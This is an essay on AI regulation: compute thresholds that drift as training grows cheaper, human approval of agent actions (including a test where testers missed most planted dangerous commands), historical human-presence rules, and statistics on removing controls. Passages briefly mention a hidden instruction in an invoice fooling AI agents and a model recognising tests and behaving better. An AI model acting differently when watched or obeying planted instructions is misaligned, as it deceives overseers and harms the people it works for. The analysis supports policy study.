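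During the delay the law drifts, meaning that its effect changes as circumstances change, even though its text stays the same. Jacob Hacker described this process in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). American employers had cut back health insurance and traditional pensions while the main social programmes stayed largely intact, so families carried more of the risk themselves. Hacker also argued that politicians who lack the votes to repeal a programme can still weaken it by blocking every attempt to update it. Unlike other ways of changing a rule's effect without repealing it, such as postponing it, drift requires no action by the legislature.

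### How 10^26 outlived its first text

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, took about 2 × 10^25, so the order was aimed at the next generation. The threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions to replace it, and the order required the secretary to keep those conditions up to date.

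President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A sitting president can revoke an executive order alone, so this one had little protection. But legislators had already begun copying its 10^26 threshold. It appeared in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in early July 2026. It is "modeled substantially after" the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

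The FRONTIER Act repeats even the order's phrasing. Both texts cover models trained "using a quantity of computing power greater than" the threshold, measured in "integer or floating-point operations". The House text of the Act misprints the figure as "10✖26", but the summary from Lori Trahan's office gives the intended 10^26.

| Text | Threshold | Position in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
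|---|---|---|---|
| **US executive order** | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | The president, or the Secretary of Commerce under the order |
| **California SB 53** | 10^26 | In force | The legislature and governor |
| **New York RAISE Act** | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The legislature and governor |
| **Illinois SB 315** | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | The legislature and governor |
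| **FRONTIER Act** | 10^26 | A bill in Congress | A Commerce Department official, upwards only, or Congress |
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | In force | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |

Copying a definition lets legislators avoid reopening a technical argument and gives developers one number to check instead of several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "a de facto national compliance standard". But a figure that one president could delete in a day is now in three statutes. Changing it in all of them requires the consent of six legislative chambers and three governors, unless vetoes are overridden. SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions regularly, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft Great American AI Act has a similar provision, but those officials can only recommend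 an update.

### The same capability for less computing

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These models include some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers reinforcement learning and other work after the first stage of training. The FRONTIER Act also counts those operations, so the figure can fairly be compared with the legal threshold.

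A fixed compute threshold misses more capable models over time mainly because training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 4.6 × 10^23 three years later, a 216-fold reduction (6 × 6 × 6). The estimate is uncertain, but a rate half as fast would lead to a similar conclusion.

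| Years later | Operations for the same capability, sixfold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Companies stay covered by the laws for longer than this suggests. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above the threshold, and Anthropic's largest models may be above it, given Kaplan's wording. But many of the duties apply to particular models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety framework has to cover its frontier models, and losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if that model is above the threshold. An agent running on a smaller but equally capable model could break into another company's systems without triggering a report.

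Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that this gap has already mattered, because relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left the Hugging Face intrusion outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But the models in that incident were OpenAI's, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

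Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and in June 2026 it proposed 10^25 instead. The new threshold would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains more efficiently, so the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals. At a sixfold yearly gain, though, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress, so a legislature that adopted 10^25 and never updated it would soon face the same problem again.

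### The case for a crude first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds have always regarded them as an imprecise measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend them as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when no one can yet test the model, and an authority can check the estimate against records of chips and cloud use. Because large training runs are expensive, most small companies and university laboratories fall below the threshold and don't have to prove that their models are harmless.

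The rival measures also have flaws. Capability tests come after training and need constant replacement as models master them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan supports sharing such data but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make an agent much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

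Being checkable is also less of an advantage than it sounds. Outsiders had overestimated how much computing was used to train Claude, and they learned this only because Anthropic decided to publish. An inspector with access to the company's records could have found out earlier, but a law would have to grant that access.

Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than catching a harmless one, because a later test can clear the harmless model, but there may be no later test for the dangerous one. This argues for setting a compute threshold low and accepting some unnecessary assessments. It also makes drift a bigger problem than defenders of compute thresholds sometimes allow, since a crude threshold can still be useful, but not if it gets easier to slip under every year.

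### A threshold that officials may only raise

To keep its numerical thresholds current, the FRONTIER Act would require the new Under Secretary of Commerce to review them at least every two years and publish a decision. But the review would consider only "whether an increase is warranted", and the official could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Undoing a mistaken increase would apparently require an act of Congress.

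The same clause also covers the bill's money thresholds, where it makes good sense. Inflation gradually brings smaller companies above a fixed revenue figure, so officials have to raise the figure to keep the same companies covered. Algorithmic progress instead lets increasingly capable models fall below a fixed number of operations. The bill requires the official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and choose the level that best separates catastrophic risks from other activity, but the official cannot choose 10^25 operations even if that is the best level.

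There is still a reasonable case for the restriction. Lowering the threshold would expose new companies to penalties of up to $1 million a day without a vote in Congress, while raising it only frees companies from duties. Legislators who distrust regulators may accept a new agency only if it cannot expand its own jurisdiction. Cheaper hardware will also let more developers cross 10^26, even if their models are far behind the leading ones. And some capabilities become less dangerous over time, for instance when defenders use AI to fix software flaws that attackers' agents would have exploited.

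David Sacks, now a former White House adviser, has made the small-company argument most insistently. In an October 2026 post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that Anthropic's draft bill, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he added that compliance costs could give richer laboratories an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the bill's threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later makes that figure a poor guide to Anthropic's models, at least.

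The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests address much of Sacks's worry. A developer has to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A lower compute threshold would still require smaller developers to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents. That is a real burden, but most of Silicon Valley is unlikely to face it soon. Congress could let officials raise or lower the compute threshold, and rely on the revenue and spending tests to exempt small companies from the framework and audit requirements.

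### Europe's easier procedure

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties on testing and security. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of business users.

The number is much easier to amend than the rest of the act. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, a decision that the Parliament and Council have authorised in advance. The change takes effect unless one of them objects, normally within three months. Both are still veto players in Tsebelis's sense, but they now have to object to block a change, so the old number no longer stays in place just because Parliament is busy or indifferent.

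The Commission must keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art", but the procedure doesn't specify whether that means raising or lowering it. The threshold should rise as developers spend more on training if the aim is to cover the few most advanced models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger. Officials who disagree about this may leave it at 10^25 even though they are free to change it.

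### Fifty years of the $10,000 report

The United States has not changed its threshold for reporting cash transactions since 1972. That year the Treasury, acting under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, set the threshold at $10,000 and did not index it to inflation. Consumer prices have since risen about eightfold, so an equivalent threshold in 2026 would be roughly $80,000. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, which favours lighter regulation, points out that $10,000 once bought two Corvettes and that the Supreme Court accepted the rule because it covered "abnormally large" transactions.

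Banks and other businesses filed more than 10 million cash reports a year by the mid-1990s and about 20 million in 2023. Much stricter enforcement in the 1980s and economic growth contributed to the increase, but inflation was also a large cause. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut recent filings by about 90%.

The figure was in the Treasury's own regulation and could have been raised at any time without a vote in Congress, so veto players cannot explain this case. More likely, officials left it alone because they had little to gain from raising it. Banks paid for the reports and investigators sometimes found them useful, while an official who raised the threshold risked being blamed for any criminal whose deposits then went unreported.

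Pressure for a change has become strong and bipartisan. In June 2026, members of Congress urged FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, to raise its outdated thresholds. They estimated that complying with the whole Bank Secrecy Act, which covers more than cash reports, costs $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that an increase was possible, although the agency had left it out of a related rule proposal (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still only considering higher thresholds, perhaps linked to how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

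Attempts to lower such thresholds have had little more success. FinCEN imposed a $1,000 reporting threshold on money-service businesses near the Mexican border, but through an order limited to certain places and dates (PolicyRisk, *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules*). In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped plans to cut two related $3,000 thresholds to $250 for some cross-border transfers (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026).

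The cash rule covered more transactions each year, and banks that had to file millions of extra reports complained to Congress, which took decades to respond. But hardly anyone complains about a compute threshold that covers less over time, because developers whose models fall below it have less work to do. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is unusual, and most of the pressure to update compute thresholds will probably come only after a model below the line has caused harm.

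## Rules that require a human to be present

A rule that a person must approve or supervise a machine is harder to overlook than an outdated compute threshold, because somebody has to pay that person, or wait for them, every day. Such rules have ended before on roads, railways and aircraft, sometimes decades after the person was no longer needed. For AI agents, the requirement takes two main forms: a legal duty in Europe to make human oversight possible, and prompts that ask users for permission before an agent acts.

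### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

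The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Suppose an agent reads 5,000 job applications. Spending two minutes checking each one would take a recruiter 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the employer would save little by using the agent. The recruiter could probably check a sample instead, read the cases that were difficult for the agent, and look for warning signs such as a sudden fall in the number of women on the shortlist.

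The stop button suits agents less well because, under the article, a halt should leave the system in a "safe state", and an agent that has already sent 3,000 rejection emails has no such state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, but has no clear duty to set up the more complex measures the provider specified. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a similar criticism of the awareness duty, arguing that a focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

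Much will therefore depend on the European technical standard for human oversight, which Nannini and colleagues list as an unfinished draft. Article 14 is general enough to still apply after large changes in how agents work. A standard or an auditor's checklist that turned it into a fixed number of approvals would be more likely to become outdated.

### What 41 policies assumed about people

Article 14 is one of many rules that require human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

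Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, because an agency can add a person who signs whatever the algorithm recommends. The AI Act seems to avoid this loophole. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

Most of the research Green reviewed suggests a deeper problem, which is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm's recommendation is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges did override risk scores, but often to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes made people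 trust wrong answers more.

Catching an algorithm's mistakes is difficult partly because an agency usually adopts the algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Staff do sometimes succeed. Green cites a study of child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. People also do better if they have to record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's prediction. Most of this evidence concerns single predictions, whereas an agent's actions may need approval hundreds of times a day, which is likely to make careful review harder.

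Green also warns that a human reviewer can make a bad system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court doubted the accuracy of a risk score but let judges use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. There was no reason to use the score unless it could change a sentence, and in that case a judge's discretion was weak protection against its errors. Green would require agencies to show evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed human oversight work, and to get public approval, before adopting either.

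### How people answer an agent's requests

Developers of coding agents have measured how users supervise the agents. These agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category, but the measurements are the best evidence so far of what happens when software asks for permission many times a day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the company's agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

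The interruptions show that experienced users were paying attention, but not necessarily watching for harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Actions that looked harmful were not among the five most common reasons.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this alone is weak evidence that they weren't checking, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. An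 automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| **Both the tester and the automated reviewer** | 137 |
| **Only the automated reviewer** | 800 |
| **Only the tester** | 6 |
| **Neither** | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. A person who saw just one request a day, always a serious one, might also do much better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against constant prompts but weaker evidence against human review in general.

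OpenAI describes the same fatigue among users of its agent Codex, which by default asks before it acts outside a restricted workspace. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions in which manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these, and only three ended with a question to the user. They also report that frustrated users switch the restrictions off, or write rules so broad that the agent rarely has to ask. A strict approval rule can therefore protect people less than a milder one.

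The approval prompt has proved easy to remove. Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. The software company Cursor has done the same for new users of its coding agent because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, as Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. An Anthropic developer interviewed by the programmer Simon Willison could barely remember pressing "yes". No law had required these prompts, and the companies could change them with a software update.

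Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action. Its data support this, but it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since business customers who used automated review completed about 25% more code changes. The company still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The person walking ahead of the locomotive

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required three people to operate a steam locomotive on a public road. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses pass. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. The act suited the machines of the time, which weighed up to 14 tons, frightened horses and could block a narrow lane, but people later cited it as an example of foolish regulation.

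In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and reduced the distance to 20 yards, but it still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. Some counties exceeded their powers by continuing to insist on the flag, and West Sussex wanted a second flag behind the vehicle. Local authorities worried about their roads. Some historians suspect that railway and horse-carriage interests also supported the restrictions, but others dispute this.

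The rule began to look absurd when French and German engineers built light motor vehicles. Would-be car makers and enthusiasts such as Harry Lawson and Sir David Salomons lobbied for change. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old speed limits and the requirement to have a walker, but left heavy locomotives under separate rules. Legislators could say that a car was a different kind of machine, so they did not have to decide that the old precaution had been useless.

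### Firemen on diesel trains

Firemen tended the boilers of steam locomotives. Diesels had no fire to tend, but in 1937 the American firemen's union won an agreement that placed firemen on most of them. The union argued that a second person could watch the track and take over if the driver fell ill. The railways called this featherbedding, or paying people for unnecessary work.

President Eisenhower appointed a commission in 1960, and two years later it concluded that diesels in freight and yard service did not need firemen. The union rejected the finding. In August 1963, with a national strike hours away, Congress ordered binding arbitration, the first time it had done so in peacetime. The arbitrators let the railways eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay, and many with less received severance pay or offers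 of other work. The union reopened the dispute when the arbitrators' ruling expired, and the two sides did not settle it until 1972, long after diesels had replaced steam.

The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, and in 2024 adopted a rule requiring two crew members on most trains. A requirement for human presence can therefore return after the matter seemed settled.

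### The third seat in the cockpit

From 1948, American regulators required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. The engineer monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In the 1960s, regulators replaced the weight test with an assessment of the crew's workload in each new design. They certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots, but the pilots' union still wanted three people in the cockpit and got a third crew member at several airlines.

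By 1981, manufacturers were preparing a new generation of jets with automated systems, and the union threatened to stop work over crew size. President Reagan appointed a task force in March, and the union agreed to accept its findings. The task force reported in July that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. It could study the accident records of jets with two-person crews because they had been flying for more than a decade.

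Boeing then converted some early 767s that it had built with three-person cockpits. Older types such as the 727 kept their flight engineers until airlines retired the aircraft. As with road locomotives, the requirement disappeared mainly because it never applied to new machines.

### Safety drivers in driverless cars

Companies first tested self-driving cars with a person ready to take the wheel. California began allowing tests without one in 2018, under a separate permit that requires a communication link to a remote operator. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Tesla started its service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began removing these employees from some cars in January 2026.

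The rule that a human must be present has stayed in place where its defenders are stronger or lawmakers are more cautious. In February 2026, Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed both, but Governor Newsom vetoed them.

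A safety driver may also fail to prevent a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

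### What ended each rule

| | Evidence | Arbitration or inquiry | Compensation | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Walker ahead of a locomotive** | Light cars plainly differed from traction engines. | No. | No. | Decisive. Car makers wanted a new market. |
| **Fireman on a diesel** | A commission found most of the jobs unnecessary, but the union disagreed. | Decisive. Congress imposed it. | Severance pay and protection for long service. | No. The same railways had employed firemen for decades. |
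| **Third cockpit crew member** | Decisive. Two-pilot jets had a long record. | The union agreed in advance to accept the result. | Engineers kept their places on older aircraft. | Manufacturers had new models to sell. |
| **Safety driver in a car** | Companies collected data from supervised driving. | State agencies decide on permits. | Little. | Decisive where states allowed them. |

Evidence alone was not enough to remove the firemen, because the people who would lose their jobs could stop the trains. It was enough in the cockpit dispute partly because the union had accepted who would decide before it knew the decision. Compensation mattered most where people depended on the rule for their livelihood.

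For AI agents, new entrants are the strongest of these forces. Nearly every developer wants to sell agents that can work for hours without stopping, and the user who approves their actions usually wants the same. For programmers, approving actions is a chore, so nobody has to compensate them for losing it. Evidence exists for coding, although the developers produced or commissioned most of it. It will be harder to collect for recruitment, where a bad rejection may look much like a good one. Deciding how much evidence is enough is a separate statistical problem.

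There is no equivalent for AI agents of the 1981 task force, whose verdict both sides agreed to accept. Software development may have little need for one, because the companies can simply change a default setting. Disputes are more likely over decisions about people. California's No Robo Bosses Act mainly benefits workers whom an employer might dismiss, so severance pay for the human reviewers would not satisfy them. Some of those workers may also want a person to hear their case, even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Evidence about error rates would not settle whether they should get such a hearing, and a rule that guarantees one for that reason could last a long time and still be appropriate.

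### A check, or someone to blame

A rule that requires a human can also last because it protects the organisation using the machine from blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. Green points out that the chief had chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

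An approval button can do the same for an agent's developer or an employer. Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice after a clerk has approved 400 genuine ones that day. The company can discipline the clerk and leave the system as it was. That gives it a reason to keep the approval step even if the clerk almost never catches a fraud, and the clerk may be too junior to object. A useless control could therefore become entrenched even with no union or new agency to defend it and no money already spent on equipment.

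A person can act as a check only if they have enough time and information to judge the request and can refuse it without being punished for the delay. Even then, a low refusal rate could mean either that the agent is reliable or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. Anthropic's planted commands were a test of this kind. A regulator could require banks and employers to run similar tests on the people who supervise their agents, and to change the approval step if those people miss most of the planted errors.

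## Deciding that a control is no longer needed

Planted errors can reveal that a reviewer has stopped reading, but they don't show how an agent would behave without a reviewer. Suppose a person at a bank has approved every payment by its AI agents for two years, and no serious error has got through. The approvals may be the reason for that record, or the agents may not need them. The bank can find out only by letting the agents make some payments without approval, and whoever authorises that will have to answer for the result.

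### What a control hides

While a control operates, nobody records what happens without it. The nearest substitute is a list of the requests the reviewer refused. If an attentive reviewer refused nothing in two years, the agents probably proposed few bad payments. But the list leaves out anyone the control deterred. A fraudster who knows that a person reads every invoice may send no false ones until the bank drops the check.

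The bank could exempt a random sample of payments from approval and compare the results. It would make sense to start with small payments, where a mistake loses little money, but fraudsters care least about those.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the agents make 10,000 payments alone without a serious incident. If each payment has the same independent chance p of going badly wrong, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest p that still gives a clean record 5% of the time is about 3 in 10,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For any large number n of clean trials, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

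Even at a rate of 3 in 10,000, agents that take a million actions a day would cause 300 serious incidents a day.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Incidents a day at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 0.003, or about one a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But to rule out more than about one incident a year, the bank would need a billion incident-free actions, or nearly three years of running at full scale without the control. A single incident in the trial would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

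The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, and agents' actions often aren't. The 10,000 payments might come from 100 long tasks, and an agent that misreads its instructions at the start of a task may get every later payment wrong. If whole tasks succeed or fail together, the bank has only 100 trials, and up to 3% of tasks could still go wrong. Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses. If an instruction hidden in an invoice fools one copy, it will probably fool the rest, and earlier payments are weak evidence of how the copies would handle it.

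Trials also may not represent ordinary use. Developers choose the tasks, and a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model's values, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always meet such ideals. When the developer releases a new model, the old record describes a system that the bank no longer uses.

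Evidence could also come from inspecting the model itself. An engineer who could explain why a model refuses fraudulent payments would need fewer trials, just as engineers who understand a bridge's structure do not need to test it by driving a billion lorries over it. Nobody can yet explain the most capable models in this way.

### Why an official keeps a useless control

Even with good evidence, the person who decides may have little reason to act on it. Let p now be the yearly chance that removing a control leads to a serious incident, H the harm from that incident, and C the yearly cost of the control. Society gains from removal if

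pH < C.

The official responsible faces a different calculation. If an incident follows the removal, the official suffers blame worth a fraction b of the harm. If the removal goes well, the official gets credit worth a fraction g of the savings. The official therefore removes the control only if

p × bH < gC, which is the same as pH < (g/b) × C.

The official would choose what is best for society if blame and credit were proportionate (g/b = 1). But g is smaller than b, because an incident makes headlines while savings are spread thinly over many companies. Suppose the control costs 10 million a year, an incident would cost 100 million, b is 1% and g is 0.1%. Society should drop the control if the yearly chance of an incident is below 10%, but the official will wait until it is below 1%. If the chance is 2%, the official will keep the control, even though removing it would save society an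 average of 8 million a year (10 million less 2% of 100 million).

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, described the same pressure in 1974. He said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a new drug, but hearings to criticise its approvals were too frequent to count. This pressure can be countered. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists publicly blamed the agency for its delays, and it sped up access to experimental drugs. The activists had made inaction worse for officials, which means a higher g in the inequality.

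A private company may make the opposite mistake. It keeps all of the savings but may pay for only a quarter of the harm, with customers and strangers bearing the rest. It then removes the control if p × H/4 < C, which in this example means whenever p is below 40%. So a useless control could last for decades in a statute, while a company could drop a useful one within months. This is one reason to examine the evidence carefully when developers replace human approval of agents' actions, even where the evidence supports the change, as it does for coding agents.

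The official's caution is also easier to defend when the possible harm is enormous. If an incident would cost 100 billion, society should keep a control that costs 10 million a year unless the yearly chance of an incident is below 1 in 10,000. No short trial could show that the chance is that low, so the official may be right to keep the control, whatever the motive.

### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

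Aviation regulators relaxed one control in stages. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine, because the piston engines of the time often failed. Jet engines proved much more reliable, but under the rule twin-engined jets still had to take detours across the Atlantic, or airlines had to use aircraft with three or four engines.

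In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. Each extension required a better record. The regulators looked for no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, and about 0.02 for 180. An airline normally also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before flying at 180.

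A rough calculation shows why the longer limit could be safer. On a seven-hour flight at the stricter rate, the chance that either engine shuts down is 2 × 7 × 0.00002 = 0.00028. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 60 million flights. At the looser rate with a two-hour diversion, the result is about one in 14 million.

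Multiplying the engines' probabilities of failure is valid only if they fail independently, and sometimes they don't. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost oil, and the crew reached Miami on the one engine they could restart. Rules for extended flights therefore discourage airlines from having one mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine jet during the same maintenance visit.

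Regulators later relied on testing as well as service records. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before it carried its first passengers in 1995, after a long programme of engine and flight tests. In 2014, European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes. The 60-minute limit is still the default for an airline without special approval, so regulators never had to decide that it was no longer needed. They could also shorten an airline's limit if its engines began to fail more often.

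This worked partly because evidence about engine reliability could still accumulate under the old rule. The 60-minute limit reduced the harm from an engine failure without preventing the failure itself. An engine that failed 40 minutes from an airport still counted as a failure, but the aircraft usually landed safely. Boeing and the airlines also wanted the longer routes badly enough to pay for the tests and press the regulators for a decision, which made it harder for officials to do nothing.

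A bank could copy the method by letting agents pay up to $1,000 alone, counting the errors, and raising the limit to $10,000 once the error rate was low enough. Writing down the required rate in advance would also protect the official, who could point to an agreed standard if something went wrong. The comparison is weaker in two respects. Airlines fly the same engine design for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, so regulators would have to decide how much of the old model's record counts for the new one. Payment agents, unlike engines, also attract fraudsters, and some attacks become worthwhile only at $1 million, so a clean record at $1,000 is little evidence that an agent would withstand them.

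### Controls meant for the current phase

Staged relaxation assumes that people want to loosen a control once the evidence is good enough. For AI, people disagree about whether controls should ever be loosened and what evidence would be enough.

Askell and colleagues regard present controls as provisional. They ask Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight "during the current phase of development", even over its broader ethical judgement. Oversight here means that the appropriate people can stop, correct or retrain a model. A model may object or refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way.

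One argument for oversight compares four cases. If a model has good values, accepting oversight does little harm, because overseers will rarely need to overrule it. If it has bad values, oversight may prevent a disaster. Without oversight, a model with good values may do well, but only by luck, and one with bad values could be catastrophic. Since nobody can yet verify which values a model has, this argument supports oversight despite its drawbacks.

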